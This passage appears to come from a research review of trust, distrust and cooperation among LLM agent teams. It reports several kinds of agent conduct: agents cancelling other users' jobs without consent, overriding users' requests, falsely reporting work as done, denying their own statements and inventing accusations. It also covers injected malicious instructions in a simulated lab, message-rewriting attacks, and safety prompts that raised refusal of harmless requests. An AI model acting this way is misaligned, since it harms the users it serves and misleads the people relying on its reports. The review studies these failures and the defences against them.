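Reported rates of withheld information vary widely. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports 0.8% for withheld information and 1.9% for ignored input from another agent, although these may be Cemri and colleagues' figures rather than new measurements. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the same definitions and found withholding in 18.5% of conversations.

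The second set of conversations included hidden profile tasks from HiddenBench, where every agent has facts that the others need. The models were small and the judge was a different model, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the gap most likely exists because agents with more private information have more chances to leave something out. We can't infer much about trust from a team's withholding rate unless we know how much private information its members had. Training made the models in the second study ignore their teammates less often, but withholding stayed at 18.7%, which suggests that the two failures have different causes.

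### Programming in separate copies

*CooperBench* tested whether being able to talk helps two programming agents. In each of its 652 tasks, the agents add different features to separate copies of the same program. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's copy. Software then merges their changes, and the result must pass the tests for both features. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

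The researchers also ran the tasks without the message channel. The channel made no statistically significant difference to success for any of the five models. For four of them, it significantly reduced merge conflicts, where both agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where the first message contained a plan, compared with 51% of the other runs.

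Agents avoided each other's lines, so they very likely believed at least some of what they read. The messages seem to have failed because agents told each other where they would edit but often not what the new code would do. In one case, two agents divided the lines of a file successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use, and their features didn't work together.

To find the causes of failure, the researchers read 50 failed traces by hand:

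| Cause | Share | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | 42% | An agent described its work clearly, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left out information or didn't answer questions |

Some of the commitment failures involved too much trust. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on that report, but the merged program didn't contain the check.

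Expectation failures are the most likely to come from distrust, because an agent that disbelieves its partner's plan would also act as if the plan didn't exist. *CooperBench* suggests that this distrust may come from training, because developers teach models to be cautious about claims they can't verify. That caution makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead the model. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy can't check what the partner reports, so it may disregard the report. *CooperBench* presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. An agent could also have read the plan and forgotten to allow for it.

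If agents habitually verified everything, we would expect to see signs such as requests for proof or attempts to look at the evidence. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found almost none in more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations and had private documents. Some scenarios were cooperative, but in others the agents were buyers and sellers with opposing interests, or one agent had secret orders to cover something up. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

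This counts against the idea that current models automatically check what other agents tell them. An agent could still ignore a claim without checking it or saying so.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that lead agents with a full directory of other agents often contacted none of them, then reported that documents were "not provided" when an agent in the directory had them. Whether they made contact depended mostly on the wording of the task: they wrote to the others when the task identified who held the missing documents, and rarely when it didn't. Their silence is easy to mistake for distrust, but an agent that suspected its peers would have had the same reason to avoid them under either wording.

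### One agent for everybody, or one each

Distrust might be more common when agents work for different people who want the same limited resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this arrangement with up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers' agents shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The budget was too small for all the jobs.
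- Programmers' agents shared the machines that test code before a release deadline.
- Patients' agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, which meant moving routine ones.
- Personal assistants filled a joint food order or trip booking, in which one person had made a particular request.

The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best possible outcome. For the clinic and the joint orders, this is the percentage of cases that succeeded.

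| Setting | One agent for all | One agent each, with messages | What helped the teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Code release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | Telling agents the priority order and dropping the last change |
| Clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 | Stricter rules about booking the same day |
| Joint orders | 88 / 75 | 44 / 37 | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages |

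The teams did worse than the single agent in every setting, but the fixes suggest that distrust wasn't the main reason. They gave the agents priorities and ways to act on them, but no added reason to trust each other. On the token budget, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, though teams of sixteen did not. In the code release, teams that knew the priority order and dropped the last change reached 97%. In the clinic, the new rules raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent.

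Missing information and disbelief also explain the clinic failures poorly. In half of the scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. When Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient in time in those scenarios, at least one agent knew every relevant fact in 80% of cases. The agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's teams did better when they couldn't send direct messages (81% against 70% on comparable runs), since they could still share facts through the patients' notes.

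### Takeovers, overrides and invented claims

Some of what these agents did looks hostile. In the token budget setting, agents running GPT or Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, perhaps because somebody had to cut the less valuable jobs. Users whose jobs disappeared would still have good reason to object. (A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.)

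In the joint orders, agents overrode the person who had made the request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. But an override can be well-meant. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asks for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the budget can feed his colleagues properly. If an agent orders him an expensive main course instead, it has overridden him, but the act is closer to generosity than hostility.

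The assistants also made unfounded claims about people. A judge model found at least one in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that overrides or unfounded claims caused the failures, but checking such claims with the person's own agent would be justified caution.

Much of the failure in these orders has a simpler explanation than distrust, which is that the request often didn't reach the ordering agent in time. The request had been sent to that agent in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it had reached the agent's context (the text the model can read) in only 47% to 67% of them. The agent followed the request 56% to 68% of the time when it arrived in time, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't. In a log, a request the agent never read would look like one it had ignored.

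The researchers then reran failed orders with a rule in the software that blocked checkout while messages were unread:

| Reruns of failed orders that honoured the request | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

With Opus 5, 54.5% of the reruns failed again when nothing was changed, compared with 26.9% under the rule that made agents read the messages. The rule therefore prevented about half of the repeated failures, and the figure for Sonnet 5 is similar. If the agents had been rejecting the requests because they distrusted the senders, the rule should have helped much less.

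In the remaining failures, the agent had the request but the order still didn't match it. Distrust could explain some of these, but so could forgetfulness or the agent's belief that it knew better. Written house rules against changing other people's items raised success only to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5, and overrides still occurred in most runs.

### Suspicion in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, keep memory files and pursue open-ended goals, such as running an online shop. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes its daily work in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The clear suspicion she describes between agents occurred in a game designed to include traitors.

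The agents were building a role-playing game together. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and those that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. An agent running a DeepSeek model noticed badly indented code by GPT-5, converted the irregular spaces into a string of Es and Gs, and treated the string as a possible hidden egg. The spacing contained no such pattern, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

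In another round, the group voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, a human administrator confirmed that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand. One of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues." A later session that read only this note would not know that the administrator had confirmed the failure.

These incidents show that agents can invent evidence against a colleague when they know some members may be saboteurs, but not how often this happens when the rules don't include saboteurs. Kozobarich reports that agents in ordinary Village work tended to trust a consensus too much. Even during the game, they sometimes gave up correct suspicions too easily. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the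 timestamped logs, but by the end of the day the group had begun to doubt its own records, and the agent that had spotted the confession apologised.

### Rare, or just unlabelled?

Open distrust seems to be rare in ordinary teams. Accusations and refusals are easy to notice, and the people who described Pitre and colleagues' traces used their own words, not a fixed list of labels. But most of what they found fitted a taxonomy dominated by premature agreement and failed corrections. The other studies also contain many examples of agents that believed too much, read too late or didn't realise what another agent needed.

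Quiet distrust is much harder to rule out, because a labeller without a category for it will probably record a disbelieved message as ignored input, the same as an overlooked one. The prompt Pitre and colleagues gave a model for suggesting labels listed examples such as overconfidence and poor persuasion, but nothing about suspicion. The model could still have suggested a label for suspicion, but was probably less likely to without an example.

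Most of these tasks were also too short for lasting distrust to develop. The debates lasted at most five rounds, and the programming agents had 100 actions each and no history with their partners. Agents that share a codebase for months have many more chances to overwrite each other's work and to read old complaints about it. Anthropic based its experiment with three agents and one backend on behaviour it had seen in real use. Such conflicts therefore happen outside experiments, but the company did not say how often.

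Researchers could estimate how often unstated distrust occurs by using existing traces. They could find points where an agent ignored a correct message, then rerun the model from there with a different sender's name on the message. If the agent accepted the message much more often under the new name, that would suggest the failure came from distrust of the sender, a cause that current taxonomies have no label for.

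## What restores cooperation

Interventions can work at any step between the trigger of distrust and a worse result. File locks remove some triggers by stopping agents from overwriting each other's work. For later steps, researchers have tried making agents cautious without making them suspicious of everyone, filtering the messages they receive, giving them better ways to communicate, and making one agent responsible for a shared goal.

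### Caution without general suspicion

Robinson and colleagues found that a general warning protects agents from bad advice but also makes them ignore good advice. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared general safety instructions with the less direct method of giving each agent an invented memory of handling a malicious request well.

Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. After the manager received a research task and began to hand out work, the researchers sent another agent a malicious instruction, such as one to mix certain chemicals because of a fake emergency. Compromised agents often passed the instruction on in their own words. If an agent ran code that made the laboratory's robot mix the chemicals, the laboratory exploded. The researchers tested five OpenAI models and ran 36 simulations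 for each combination of defence and model.

Two of the defences added lines to every agent's instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two defences began each agent's memory with an invented exchange in which the agent either refused a malicious request (passive) or refused it and alerted the others (active). None of these exchanges involved explosions. In one, somebody asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address.

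The researchers measured the downside by giving agents six odd but harmless requests during normal work and counting how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

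The active memory protected the laboratory about as well as the two instructions did, without making agents refuse more harmless requests. With 180 simulations per defence, the differences in protection between these three could easily be due to chance, and so could the passive memory's gain of 6.6 points over no defence. The drop in accepted requests under the instructions is too large to be due to chance. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the two instructions and the passive memory each prevented every explosion, but the instructions cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 26% or less, while the passive memory left it unchanged.

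Peigné and colleagues conclude that defences tend to reduce collaboration, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this "security tax" as an observed trade-off. In these results, however, only the instructions reduced collaboration. Perhaps an example shows an agent more clearly what a malicious request looks like, whereas an agent told to watch for anything suspicious also refuses requests that are merely odd.

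The averages combine models that responded very differently. The instructions lowered the share of GPT-3.5 simulations without an explosion from 86% to 72% or less, and GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory half the time with or without the passive memory. The safety measure also counts a laboratory as safe even if its agents stopped talking to each other. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for collaboration, and they didn't measure whether the agents finished their research.

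### Scoring each message

Another approach leaves the agents as trusting as they are and has separate software check their messages. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this using a language model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each earlier token affects what the model computes next. Each of the model's layers has many units, called heads, which calculate separate sets of these weights in parallel.

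The software gives a message and its context to Llama 3.1 8B. If α₁ to αₙ are the weights that one head gives to the message's n tokens, the head's score is their geometric mean:

(α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging each head's score over the 32 layers gives 32 numbers per message. Six small statistical models, trained on messages with known faults, use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any probability is above its threshold, the software withholds the message. When a factual check is inconclusive, it queries a Gemini model connected to Google Search.

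He and colleagues tested the system on small teams with four types of attack and four sets of questions. It flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages, whereas GPT-4o flagged 50% to 68% when they asked it to rate the messages. One attack, which rewrites messages so that the team refuses its task, succeeded 74% to 95% of the time without the system and 14% to 25% with it. Each check took 0.41 seconds.

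The system also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when nobody was attacking. He et al. write that accuracy without an attack drops by less than 2%, but the error rate rose by more than 2 percentage points in six of the twelve comparisons, and by 4.1 points in one of those six.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of messages are malicious, and the software catches 84% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it withholds 84 malicious ones and 693 harmless ones, so about nine in ten withheld messages are harmless. For an agent that needed one of those harmless messages, the result is the same as if a distrustful teammate had withheld it. He and colleagues chose thresholds that maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If missed attacks and false alarms are equally harmful, this is the right choice only when half of all messages are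 malicious. A real team should set the thresholds much higher.

The system also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agent, but the attackers sent bad messages nearly all the time. At the rates in the example above, about 95% of an agent's messages would have to be malicious before the system flagged 80% of them. An agent that mixes occasional lies with true reports, like the scout in Anthropic's experiment, would stay on the team.

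Factual accuracy is the hardest of the six qualities to judge. With a single threshold, the software flagged a third of the messages that had no factual error, so He and colleagues added the web search. The search can check public facts, but it can't show whether agent C in the web shop ran its tests.

### A message before each move

Players in most of the repeated games described earlier couldn't talk to each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of agents exchange one sentence each before every move. Each agent wrote its sentence without seeing the other's, and neither had to keep its word. The researchers ran 19,200 pairs for ten rounds each, and half of the pairs played without messages. They used four small open-weight models and four games, and described each game in six ways, such as a business matter or teamwork.

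Their main measure was how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Messages reduced this from 63.8% to 18.9%. An agent that always defects would also score well on this measure, so the cooperation rate is more informative. These are the results for the prisoner's dilemma:

| Model | Changes of move, without → with messages | Cooperation, without → with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
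| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% → 13% | 44% → 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% → 24% | 48% → 76% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% → 36% | 70% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% → 22% | 72% → 82% |

Averaged over the models, both players cooperated in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% without. The average score was 2.74 points with messages and 2.34 without. Constant cooperation would earn 3.

Much of this gain seems to come from correcting a quirk of Qwen and Granite. Without messages, these models switched between cooperating and defecting almost every round, even in the harmony game, where cooperating is always best. In most of the Qwen pairs that did this, both agents cooperated in one round and both defected in the next. Retaliation can't explain this pattern, because two tit-for-tat players that make the same move keep repeating it. Falcon and Gemma, whose cooperation rose by about 10 points, are therefore a better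 guide to what messages might do for ordinary agents.

Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the agent was to change its move. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, so part of the effect doesn't depend on what the partner promises. But when the researchers presented the same unrelated sentences as a message from the partner, Qwen became 8.2 points more likely to change its move than with no message. The other three models also became more likely to change their moves.

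Letting agents send a one-sentence message with each move adds very little overhead, but it doesn't always help. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, agents with messages changed their moves significantly more often than agents without them. All five used descriptions of the game as social or as teamwork.

### Probabilities instead of a bare choice

Agents could also tell each other how sure they are. Suppose A and B must decide whether to launch the web shop today, and should launch only if the chance of success is above 50%. From what A knows, the chance is 70%. B has found a problem that lowers it to 55%. If B can only say "launch", A learns nothing new and says "launch" too. If B says "55%", A can work out that B has found the problem. A also knows something that makes this problem worse and lowers the chance to 45%, so they should wait.

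*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example in which agents pick the wrong option a quarter of the time when they exchange only their choices. When they exchange exact probabilities instead, they always pick the right one.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If p is the probability that an agent's evidence supports and q is the one its partner has just reported, the agent might instead report

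½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

where c is above 1 for an overconfident agent, and λ is above 0 for an agent that leans towards whatever its partner reported. If B leans strongly towards A's 70% (λ = 1, c = 1), it reports 75%. A knows that B would report 85% if there were no problem and 55% if there were one. Since 75% is closer to 85%, A concludes that all is well.

Shi and colleagues therefore trained a small network to correct the reports. It learned from cases with known answers, using both the agent's report and the one before it. They wanted the corrected reports to be calibrated, so that moves given a 70% chance of being right would be right about 70% of the time.

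They tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on a version of Davidson and colleagues' two-agent mazes, counting a maze as solved only if every move was right. Exchanging uncorrected probabilities worked no better than naming a move for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the success rate for all four models.

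Some of that improvement came from a simple correction. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained network, though for GPT-5 the network did slightly better.

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano share longer text, including their reasoning. The models solved almost none of the mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole map. This doesn't mean that agents should stop using words, because each step in the mazes required only a choice among four moves, and it is hard to see how B could express a renamed field as a probability.

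The correction could also replace a cruder kind of distrust, in which the other agents either believe C or ignore it. If C is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, software can pass on "60%" to them instead. The software needs plenty of past cases with known answers, and C's errors have to stay fairly regular. The correction would be much less useful against an agent that lies when it matters most.

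### Making one agent responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that give less attention to safety than a single agent running the same model. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost only $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

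In one version a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a project manager divided it among eight programmers. With three of the five Claude models, the teams' programs caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the other two.

The researchers then tried three changes to how the teams worked: a group chat, a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the job, and a safety lead (a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file). They repeated the experiment with a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting as many views as possible. The table shows the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For sepsis, safety means the share of cases caught, and for news,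 the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was very effective in the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the recommender. Only combining the safety lead with the document worked fairly reliably across tasks and models. In the sepsis task, the group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview and less than half of it for Opus 4.7, but it didn't help Opus 4.6, and the average gain wasn't statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

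Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data or to fix harm they found. Once the statistical model accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This suggests the behaviours matter, but the researchers observed them rather than assigning them, so the analysis can't prove they caused the gap. The same behaviours explained little of the gap in the recommender task.

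Diffusion of responsibility is a different fault from distrust. An agent that leaves a dangerous error alone because it assumes another agent is dealing with it trusts its teammates too much. The agents in the experiment had no reason to suspect each other, since they all had the same goals. The gain in safety also doesn't measure better teamwork, because a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, at four times the permitted cost.

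### Which remedies were tested against distrust

Researchers have tested few of these remedies against distrust. The closest test is of planted memories, because Peigné and colleagues measured whether agents refused harmless requests. But the alternative remedy, safety instructions, caused most of the extra refusals. The experiment therefore shows how to protect a team without creating distrust, but not how to reduce distrust that already exists.

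Innocent explanations have the best evidence for restoring cooperation once distrust exists. They helped bring GPT-4 back to cooperating after a defection, and they preceded the truces over the backend. Nobody compared backend groups assigned to receive an explanation with groups assigned to go without one, so we don't know how much the explanations helped there. Forgiveness can stop a cycle of retaliation, but agents can retaliate without distrusting each other.

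Researchers tested the other remedies on different problems. A filter by He and colleagues blocks attacks, and messages before each move made erratic players steadier. Corrected probabilities helped agents combine what they knew. Explicit rules and bonuses for sharing worked on agents that were bargaining or had misunderstood the game. Team leaders helped when priorities were unclear, and forcing agents to read their messages helped when messages went unread.

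Some of these remedies might work less well in a team whose members already distrust each other. For example, a safety lead has to edit other agents' files. Agents that know about its role may accept the edits, but an agent that doesn't could see them as the same kind of unexplained interference that set off the sabotage over the backend.
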